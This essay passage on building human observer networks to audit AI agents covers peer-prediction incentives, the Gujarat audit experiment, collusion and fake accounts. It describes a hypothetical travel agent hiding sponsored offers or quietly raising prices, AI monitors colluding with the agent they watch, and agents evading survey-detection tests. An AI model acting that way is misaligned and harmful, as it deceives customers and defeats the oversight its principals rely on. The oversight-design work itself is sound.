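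Observers also need training. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations have to assign people to human oversight and train them. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which reports work with educators in Hawai'i, recommends levels of trust, in which newcomers start with limited tasks and take on larger roles after watching experts and showing that they are reliable. In the travel example, newcomers could check whether the word "sponsored" appears on the screen, while experienced observers decide whether a customer would understand an unusual label. Teaching takes up experienced observers' time, and a trainer who explains a rule wrongly can lead every newcomer to miss the same problems.

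Administrators can also test observers during the work by mixing in sessions whose correct verdict the administrators know, for example from payment records. Twenty test items separate good observers from poor ones only roughly. With a pass mark of 17, an observer who is right 90 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of passing, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance. About half the items should contain failures, because otherwise an observer who passes every session will score well. Each item takes as long to judge as a real session and adds nothing to the finding. Administrators also have to keep replacing items, since observers may recognise them or warn one another.

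A reputation score carries an observer's record from one job to the next, but it is only as informative as the ratings behind it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Researchers approved 99.7 per cent of submissions completed without ChatGPT and 99.6 per cent of those completed with it. An approval rate is therefore almost useless for judging how someone worked. A score based on test items would be more informative, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining such signals across studies. It would still put newcomers at a disadvantage, and observers with poor scores could return under new names unless the administrator checked their identity.

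### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Whether an administrator needs any experts depends on how well ordinary people do as a group. Allen and colleagues tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, mostly because they were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Three fact-checkers researched every article. In February 2020, 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

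The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49 per cent of the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.62. The average score of eight lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and told who had published the article, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 was not statistically significant. With 22 lay people, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rose to 0.66. In 86 per cent of comparisons between a true article and one that was not true, a crowd of 26 gave the true article a higher score.

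That benchmark is easier to reach than it looks, because averaging three experts removes some of their individual error, so any sensible rater will agree more closely with the average than with one expert. If all fact-checkers agreed with one another equally well, a fourth fact-checker's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the first three. By that standard, the crowd of 22 nearly matched a single professional. Allen and colleagues also stress that individual participants often misjudged articles even when the crowd did well, and that they could not audit how Facebook chose the articles.

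The crowd was much cheaper than professional fact-checkers. A rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings cost around 90 cents per article. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, a later series of studies, paid professional fact-checkers $10 per article. Choosing raters who knew more about politics or thought more reflectively did not significantly improve the ratings of a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement among fact-checkers, so selection mainly saves money.

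*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a later review by Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023), supports the basic result. However, asking lay people to investigate further may not help. The online-search studies found that people who look up a false article to check it can become more likely to believe it. An administrator who wants observers to investigate further may do better to give them the relevant records than to send them to a search engine.

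### What lay observers miss

Crowds are suited to judging headlines because most people know something about the news. But suppose the travel agent tells a customer that a stopover requires no visa. Few lay observers would know whether that was true, and a majority vote wouldn't help if most of them were guessing. The administrator would need someone who knows the visa rules.

Slow harms are hard to detect for a different reason: each session can look normal on its own. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that many audits treat harm as fixed, and as something auditors can define and measure outside real use, so they may miss harms that develop as a system adapts to a person. If the travel agent learned that a customer never compared prices, it could make each monthly booking 2 per cent more expensive than the last, relative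 to what other customers paid. By the twelfth booking, the relative price would be about 24 per cent higher than at the first. To catch this, observers would have to follow the same customers or test accounts for months.

Members of an affected group may notice harms that others overlook, but there is little evidence that they outperform technical auditors. In the workshop reported in *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 attendees of one conference spent 30 minutes analysing AI systems for harms to queer people. They identified harms that earlier research had documented. The researchers did not run a conventional audit of the same systems, so they could not show that one would have missed anything. The participants were professionals in related fields, and people without that background might have found less. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, lay participants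 can reason from folk theories, their own informal ideas of how a system works.

### Dividing the work between people and AI helpers

AI helpers could make up for some of these gaps. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divided an audit into steps and decided for each whether AI should do it alone, assist a person or stay out. They tried this division with 71 university students, most of whom had never tested an AI system this way. The students tried to make a shopping assistant fail, for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One helper suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report. The students decided what to send, whether to accept a flag and what to submit.

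With help, students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and they tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack, up from 2.5. Even the messages they wrote themselves worked more often than in the unaided session, perhaps because the suggestions gave them ideas. But 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session. Some also said that after seeing the suggestions they kept writing in the same style.

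The second helper, which helped with judging, was more worrying. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 attempts as successful. Some students complained that it reported too much. Even so, when it flagged a failure, the type students recorded matched its label 96 per cent of the time. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so the helpers may also have shared the assistant's blind spots.

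An observer network could therefore use AI freely to suggest where to look, but more cautiously to judge what observers find. Observers could record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and explain any change. The network should also evaluate its AI helpers, as the four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to do.

### Fatigue and over-trust

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why even conscientious people come to accept whatever a machine proposes. Someone who has to approve one step after another stops reading closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Over time, they lose the skills they no longer practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an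 irony of automation, because the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite about AI agents concerns people, particularly programmers, supervising an agent that is working for them. Outside observers have no task of their own to finish, but they face the same monotony. Someone checking the travel agent might read a thousand good sessions for every bad one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and building in points where they have to stop and think. An administrator could also compare each observer's results on test items early and late in a shift, and set shift lengths accordingly.

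### Observers who hand the task to a chatbot

A bored observer can also use a chatbot to make the judgments. Estimates of how often paid participants do this range widely, partly because researchers have measured different things. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them with the workers' submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68 per cent had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of those. The true share of submissions made with AI could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services.

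Other evidence looks worse. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from online workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. In a small Prolific trial reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Both results are compatible with the 1 per cent figure, because a researcher may notice only a few cases among thousands of answers, participants are more likely to seek help with open questions than with rating scales, and copying a question does not prove that a chatbot answered it.

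Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for participants who had left an entire survey to an AI agent, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share who failed at least one of five detection tests ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, the source of the lay crowd in the 2020 fact-checking study. Only 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person failed at least one test. Some of those who failed online may have been people pasting text or looking up answers, but the differences between platforms are large.

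The main danger for an observer network is that supposedly independent observers consult the same chatbot and make the same mistakes. A chatbot would supply at least two of three votes in about 0.03 per cent of sessions if 1 per cent of observers consulted it, and in about 37 per cent of sessions if 41 per cent did.

Older safeguards no longer help much. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, were designed to catch careless people, and language models follow instructions well. Zhang and colleagues had more success with typing patterns, questions that AI can answer but ordinary people cannot, and instructions in transparent text that only software reads. One specially built agent escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on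 a survey that paid $1. Its designer knew all the tests, so the administrator should keep its own tests secret and change them often.

Typing patterns can't be used to detect AI use by an observer who only clicks "pass" or "fail". About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's own detector does not cover. An observer network could ask for a short typed reason with some verdicts. It should also withhold payment when observers break the rules. In all 60 of the study's cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record, the worker was paid.

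### Paying for honest reports when nobody knows the truth

When the administrator can establish the truth, even occasionally, it should pay observers directly for accuracy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a small chance of verification is enough in principle, since a larger reward can make up for the low odds. If an auditor checks 1 session in 20 against payment records, a $2 bonus for each correct verdict in the checked sessions is worth an average of 10 cents per session. The checked sessions would need to include plenty of failures, for the same reason that test items do.

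Some questions, such as whether a customer would understand a label, have no record to check against. The simplest solution is to reward observers who give the same answer. An online game from 2004 showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points for matching descriptions. Lehmann explains the flaw in this method with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the exact species does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably will. Likewise, an observer who alone notices that the travel agent has mistranslated "sponsored" would lose money by reporting it.

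Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, reduces this problem by rewarding agreement according to how surprising it is. Each report earns more the better it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). The administrator uses one observer's verdict to forecast what another will say about the same session, and pays the first observer according to the forecast's accuracy.

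Suppose that, in a trial of doubtful sessions, observers found a failure 25 per cent of the time. When one found a failure, a second observer did so 70 per cent of the time. When the first found none, the second found one 10 per cent of the time. The administrator could then pay each observer, in dollars,

1 − (x − q)²

Here x is 1 if the second observer reports a failure and 0 otherwise, and q is the forecast, 0.7 for someone who reports a failure and 0.1 for someone who reports a pass. The payments are:

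| | Second observer reports a failure | Second observer reports a pass |
|---|---|---|
| First observer reports a failure | 91 cents | 51 cents |
| First observer reports a pass | 19 cents | 99 cents |

An observer who sees a failure and expects the other observer to be honest earns 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51, or 79 cents on average, by reporting it, but only 43 cents by reporting a pass. An observer who sees no failure earns 91 cents by reporting a pass and 55 cents by inventing a failure. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no observer can earn more by being dishonest while the others are honest.

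Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If every observer always reports a pass, each earns 99 cents without having to look at a session, while honest observers average 88 cents. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that this weakness is typical. It also shows that, for questions with two possible answers, a better payment rule and a small change to the method can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other.

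This repair requires the administrator to know figures like the 70 and 10 per cent above. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, without them, honest reporting can never earn observers strictly more than agreeing to swap the labels, so that "pass" means "fail" and the reverse. In practice a swap seems the smaller danger, because it would take deliberate coordination, whereas observers could drift into passing everything without speaking to one another.

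### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec offered a way to manage without those figures. The method in Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each observer for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

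The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. In an example with figures adapted from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the observers say a label is unreadable, but the average prediction across all observers was only 25 per cent. Those who answered "unreadable" score the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69. The other half answered "readable", which had a predicted share of 75 per cent, so they score ln(0.50/0.75), or −0.41. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

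The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An observer who cannot read the label will expect more people to have trouble with it than an observer who can. The first observer therefore expects the group to underestimate how common the problem is, and expects "unreadable" to score well even if most people disagree. This means an observer with a minority view has no reason to hide it.

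According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the proof requires a large group, shared starting beliefs, and opinions that people form independently given the true state of affairs. Under those conditions, honest answers earn a higher average information score than answers in any other equilibrium. In theory, this makes the method less vulnerable than basic peer prediction to a group that passes everything.

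Real groups may not meet the conditions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which used the method to train language models, describes a group whose members had all come to give the same answer but still predicted a mix of answers. Under the rule, they received generous scores instead of zero. If every observer reported a pass but the group had predicted that 80 per cent would, each would score ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. The advantage of honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how common each answer is, so publishing running totals would weaken the incentive.

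Some experiments have been encouraging. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which one-third were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence sparse and weak and did not yet recommend using them in policy or business. Most are so complicated that participants cannot see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive may not influence them. Lehmann also cites a 2014 experiment as evidence that participants can coordinate to manipulate their rewards.

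Lehmann also describes a trial of a simpler method with 1,284 people from Prolific. The researchers told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. These participants gave significantly more accurate answers than participants without any such incentive. An administrator could similarly pay observers for matching the verdict of a small, carefully trained panel, though observers would then learn to repeat the panel's mistakes.

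### Tokens for finding violations

In all these methods, the administrator pays for an opinion, but it can pay for proof where an observer can prove a violation. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) analyses a community whose members post content and check one another's posts against a rule. A member pays one token to post. Members short of tokens volunteer to check posts, and the system picks one volunteer at random for each post.

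Suppose first that violations are accidental and occur with probability b. A checker receives 1/b tokens for finding a violation and nothing otherwise. The average reward for a check is b × 1/b, or one token, which is the price of a post. If one post in five breaks the rule, finding a violation earns five tokens. A randomly chosen member who has enough tokens pays the reward, so the total number of tokens stays the same. The total matters because members with plenty of tokens would stop checking and members without any could not post. If the community is large and its members are patient, there is an equilibrium in which they check every post and catch every violation. In simulations with 1,000 members, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction.

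Deliberate violations change the result. Suppose a member gains 1 from an honest post, k > 1 from a post that breaks the rule, and nothing if a checker catches the violation. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can then prevent every violation. If checkers caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. Checkers would then have nothing to find and would stop looking, so members could safely break the rule again.

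The community can still keep violations rare by checking posts at random. If it checks each post with probability 1 − 1/k, a violation succeeds with probability 1/k and gains k when it does, so its average gain is 1, no more than that of an honest post. When k is 5, the community has to check 80 per cent of posts, and when k is 2, half of them. It must wait until the member has submitted a post before deciding whether to check it.

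At exactly that rate, members neither gain nor lose by breaking the rule. The community therefore chooses a small, tolerable share of violations, pays checkers as if that were the actual share, and adjusts how many posts it checks. With a target of 1 per cent and k at 5, it would check 80 per cent of posts. If violations rose to 2 per cent, it would check 90 per cent, making it unprofitable to break the rule until the share fell again.

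The model's most important assumption is that violations are easy to prove. A checker who looks at a bad post always recognises it, and can give others evidence that they can verify in almost no time. A missing "sponsored" label nearly meets this assumption if observers have the screen and the payment record, but a misleading hotel description does not. The model also assumes that the community can stop a bad post before it appears, that members sign their posts, and that checkers need tokens because they want to post. Observers of a travel agent would not need tokens, so they would want money. The checking rate is high because a violator loses only the post and pays no fine. If an unlabelled offer earned the travel company five times as much as a labelled one, the same rule would require inspecting 800,000 of the million monthly sessions before customers saw them.

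*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single checker with a small random committee when violations are a matter of judgement. Members are rewarded only when the committee declares a violation. That alone would tempt them to declare one every time, so they also lose a token whenever the majority disagrees with them. If one submission in ten is bad and the committee rarely errs, a member who correctly votes "unacceptable" earns about nine tokens. Voting "unacceptable" every time without looking gains nine tokens one time in ten and loses one token the other nine times, so it averages zero. Always voting "acceptable" loses an average of a tenth of a token per submission, while honest checking earns about 0.9.

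That calculation assumes that the other members are honest. A committee whose members all vote "acceptable" every time is also in equilibrium. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members of such a community want the rule enforced. That is plausible for the editors of an encyclopedia, but less so for strangers paid a few cents to judge a travel agent.

### Bounties, flat pay and volunteers

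An administrator without a token economy can pay for each confirmed failure, pay the same for every session, or rely on volunteers. At the 15 cents a minute that Allen and colleagues paid, an observer who spends half a minute on each session would cost 7.5 cents per session. Checking 3,000 sessions would therefore cost $225 with one observer per session and $1,125 with five.

A bounty gives observers a stronger reason to look for failures, but it makes their income unpredictable. If the travel agent fails in 1 session in 1,000, the bounty has to be $75 to pay the same average of 7.5 cents per session. An observer who checks 500 sessions has a 61 per cent chance of finding no failures and earning nothing. Bounty hunters will also prefer the places where failures are easiest to find, so their results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

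A larger bounty makes false reports more tempting. If the administrator wrongly accepts one false report in ten, a false report earns $7.50 on average, as much as 100 honest checks. Charging more than about $8.33 for each rejected report would remove the profit, but it would also discourage people with little money from reporting doubtful cases. Someone could also cause a failure on purpose and share the reward with the person who reports it. Bounties are therefore best for rare faults that the administrator can confirm from a record and that observers cannot easily provoke.

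Flat pay gives observers no reason to invent failures but also no reason to look for them, so it works only if the administrator also uses test items and stops hiring people who do badly on them. Allen and colleagues paid a flat $2.25 for the whole task. They gave no bonus for agreeing with the fact-checkers because some people distrust fact-checkers as politically biased, and a bonus would have exposed the crowd to the same complaint. An observer network risks that complaint too if the answers to its test items come from an expert whom one side distrusts, so answers from payment records are safer.

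Volunteers cost the least and may care the most, but they choose what to look at. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the fact-checking study, told ZME Science that if people can rate whatever they like, the only ones who do may be those who want to game the system. He was more worried that nobody would take part, since everyone benefits from the ratings whether or not they contribute. Customers may well report a fault that has just cost them money, but few will read thousands of ordinary sessions for free, so an administrator who needs a failure rate should expect to pay for that work.

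## Collusion, capture and fake observers

Paying observers to work honestly is less effective when somebody else pays them more to lie. The invented travel company might lose $1 million in contracts over a finding that its agent hides sponsored offers, so it could easily outbid an administrator who pays 7.5 cents a session.

The company could bribe observers directly, or capture them by making them dependent on it over several years through consulting work, free trips or the prospect of a job. Observers can also collude without the company, for example by agreeing to pass every session unread, or by failing good sessions because a rival company is paying them. One person can register fifty accounts and vote as fifty observers, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. AI monitors may also coordinate with one another or with the agent they watch.

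Collusion, capture and fake observers need different defences. An identity check can expose fifty accounts that belong to one person, but it doesn't stop a real observer from taking a bribe. Random assignment makes it hard for an operator to cultivate a particular observer, but it achieves little if one person controls half the pool.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

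*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced little reliable information, even though auditors risked losing their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

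With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
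- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

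Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. For soot and dust in the air, auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

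Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent there.

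Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator used its harshest measures (closure warnings and disconnection from utilities) in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

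### Which parts of the package worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks, because every plant under the new rules received all four together. The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it started. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

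Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant. A reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win the next contract if auditors were not assigned at random.

More frequent inspection achieved less. In a 2013 report with almost the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues gave preliminary results from a parallel trial that raised government inspections of plants from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

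Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the research. India has since added random assignment to its national rules (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary published by Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could still undermine auditors' credibility.

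An observer network could copy most of the package. Back-checking recorded sessions would be easier than back-checking factories, whose emissions change between visits. If the administrator back-checks 20 per cent of assessments at random, an observer who falsifies ten of them has an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check. The central fund would need a reliable source of money, such as a compulsory fee that operators cannot withhold after a bad finding. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time if back-checkers began colluding with auditors, so the administrator should assign back-checkers at random too.

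### Random panels

Random selection also makes it harder for an operator to know whom to bribe. Suppose the administrator draws a panel from a large pool in which some observers are corrupt. The earlier formula for majority votes gives the chance that corrupt observers form a majority, if the corrupt share of the pool replaces each observer's chance of being right:

| Corrupt share of the pool | Panel of 3 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 23 |
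|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 84% |

A panel of 11 protects well when a fifth of the pool is corrupt, but poorly when two-fifths is. If most of the pool is corrupt, larger panels protect less than smaller ones.

These figures assume that honest observers are always right. If each honest observer independently misses one failure in ten, a panel can wrongly pass a failed session with fewer corrupt members. With 20 per cent of the pool corrupt, a panel of 11 would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

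Drawing a new panel for each session prevents one unlucky draw from deciding the finding. If 20 per cent of the pool were corrupt, corrupt majorities would control about 35 of 3,000 sessions. To protect the travel company, they could hide only the failures among those 35, which would hardly change the result. But if a rival paid them to fail good sessions, they could add about 35 false failures, or nearly 12 per 1,000, when the invented measure allows fewer than 1. The administrator should therefore check reported failures against payment records before counting them.

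The administrator could also rig the draw. To rule this out, it can publish a numbered list of observers' pseudonyms and a selection formula beforehand, then apply the formula to the results of a public lottery.

### Fake observers and the limits of identity checks

If anyone can join the pool, a single person can corrupt it. In a pool with 1,000 honest observers, someone who registers 250 fake accounts controls 20 per cent of the pool. With 667 fake accounts, they control 40 per cent. Test sessions might not expose this person, who could judge honestly until an important case came up.

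The administrator could ask for an official identity document, but this would exclude people who have none. It could also require a deposit. At $20 each, 667 accounts would cost $13,340, which would deter a prankster but not a company with $1 million at stake. The deposit might also keep out honest observers with little money. Neither method prevents someone from paying real people for the use of their accounts.

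Identity checks also conflict with anonymity. Observers need anonymity because an operator that knows who they are can bribe them, sue them or close their accounts. But the administrator needs to know who they are to find out whether any of them work for the operator.

Separating identity checks from the administration of assessments can reduce the conflict. One organisation could check each person's identity and employment, then issue a single pseudonym. The administrator would see assessments only under pseudonyms, and the identity checker would not see them at all, so linking a person to an assessment would require records from both. A court or an agreed investigator could combine the records if there were evidence of bribery. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the identity checker could certify a pseudonym without seeing it. This would protect observers better, but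 nobody could later identify a corrupt observer from those records.

Checking the identity of an AI monitor is harder still. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that people can copy, modify or restart AI agents at almost no cost. If an administrator banned "Model A", its developer could change it slightly and return with "Model A.1" and a clean record. It is an open question how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. An observer network can partly avoid this problem by registering the organisation behind each monitor and giving that organisation one vote, however many copies it runs.

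An administrator can also use voting records to find suspicious accounts. Idowu and colleagues describe how authorities use statistical tests to find suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts, which they then investigate. An administrator could similarly look for accounts that repeatedly make the same unusual mistakes. Honest observers often share errors too, so a match would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

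### The UMA dispute

Some online systems avoid identity checks by tying votes to money. On Polymarket, people bet on future events, and a separate system called UMA settles disagreements about what happened. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands. Otherwise, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens held. Splitting tokens among fake accounts therefore brings no extra votes, but a rich holder can have great influence.

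In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market settled as "yes" although there was no official agreement. According to ForkLog, one token holder had voted with 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25 per cent of all votes. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon but refused refunds.

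*Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, treats this as a case of one holder changing the outcome. That is difficult to prove, because other voters must also have supported "yes" for it to win. *SoK* (2025) suggests they might have done so because token holders have an incentive to agree with the majority, and so may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. UMA keeps votes secret at first and takes tokens from those who vote incorrectly, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), but secrecy cannot stop a large holder from announcing a vote in advance.

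Voting power in UMA remains concentrated. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* cites a Bloomberg analysis of more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, nine of which accounted for half the votes. Some voters also judge their own bets. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that roughly one dispute in five had at least one voter with a direct financial stake.

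Most disputes may still be innocent. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 per cent ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. But larger sums are now at stake. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities.

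*Accord* uses tokens only to select jurors, who then have equal votes. Someone with 25 per cent of the tokens, spread over several accounts, could expect about a quarter of the seats and would control a panel of 11 about 3 per cent of the time. The older system Kleros also lets the losing side appeal to a panel of more than twice the size, so someone who bribes a panel of 11 may then face a panel of 23, and then one of 47. An observer network could use random panels and appeals without tokens, and exclude anyone with a stake in the result.

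### Rotation and sealed assessments

An observer who works with the same operator for years may come to see things its way, even without taking a bribe. Idowu and colleagues note that some public agencies rotate their staff for this reason. But rotation is not enough by itself. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The plant also chose the next auditor, so audit firms still had a commercial reason to be lenient.

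Rotation also means losing what observers have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's accounts. In the travel example, the people who judge screens could change every session, while the auditor who studies payment records might stay for two or three years.

Secrecy makes it harder for colluders to trust one another. Idowu and colleagues explain that companies in a cartel can break their agreement more safely in a sealed-bid auction, because the others do not find out immediately. Observers could seal their assessments in a similar way:

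1. Each observer writes down a verdict and a long random number, and sends the administrator only the fingerprint of the two together.
2. After voting closes, each observer reveals the verdict and the number.
3. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to check that the observer did not change the verdict.

The random number is essential because there are only two possible verdicts. Without it, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched.

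This method prevents copying, but a bribed observer can show the verdict and random number to the operator as proof of having voted as agreed. An ordinary secret ballot avoids this, but then everyone has to trust the administrator to count correctly. A unanimous result, such as 11 to 0, also reveals how everyone voted even when the ballot is secret. The administrator can reduce this problem by publishing combined totals for many panels instead of the result of each one.

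### Rewards for exposing collusion

Authorities that investigate price-fixing often offer immunity to the first company that confesses, so each member of a secret agreement has to worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a European truck cartel. The manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

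A larger conspiracy is more fragile because more people can expose it. Suppose the travel company has bribed six members of a panel, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the bribe. The chance that at least one reports it is 47 per cent. Immunity and a reward for the first to report would raise that chance, especially if later reporters received less.

A badly designed reward could encourage fraud. If the administrator paid $1,000 for exposing a plot and fined the other participant $300, two observers could invent a plot, have one report the other, and share the remaining $700. It would be safer to pay the reward from money recovered from the briber, and only after proof that the briber made an offer. The administrator should also reward observers who report a bribe they refused, since otherwise only people who had joined a plot would benefit.

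### Giving several parties the power to prevent harm

In an ordinary majority vote, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrong result. If all 11 members of a panel wrongly pass the travel agent, each can say that changing their own vote would have made no difference.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies a way to avoid this. It defines a party as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, that party could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision process has k-oversight if at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome.

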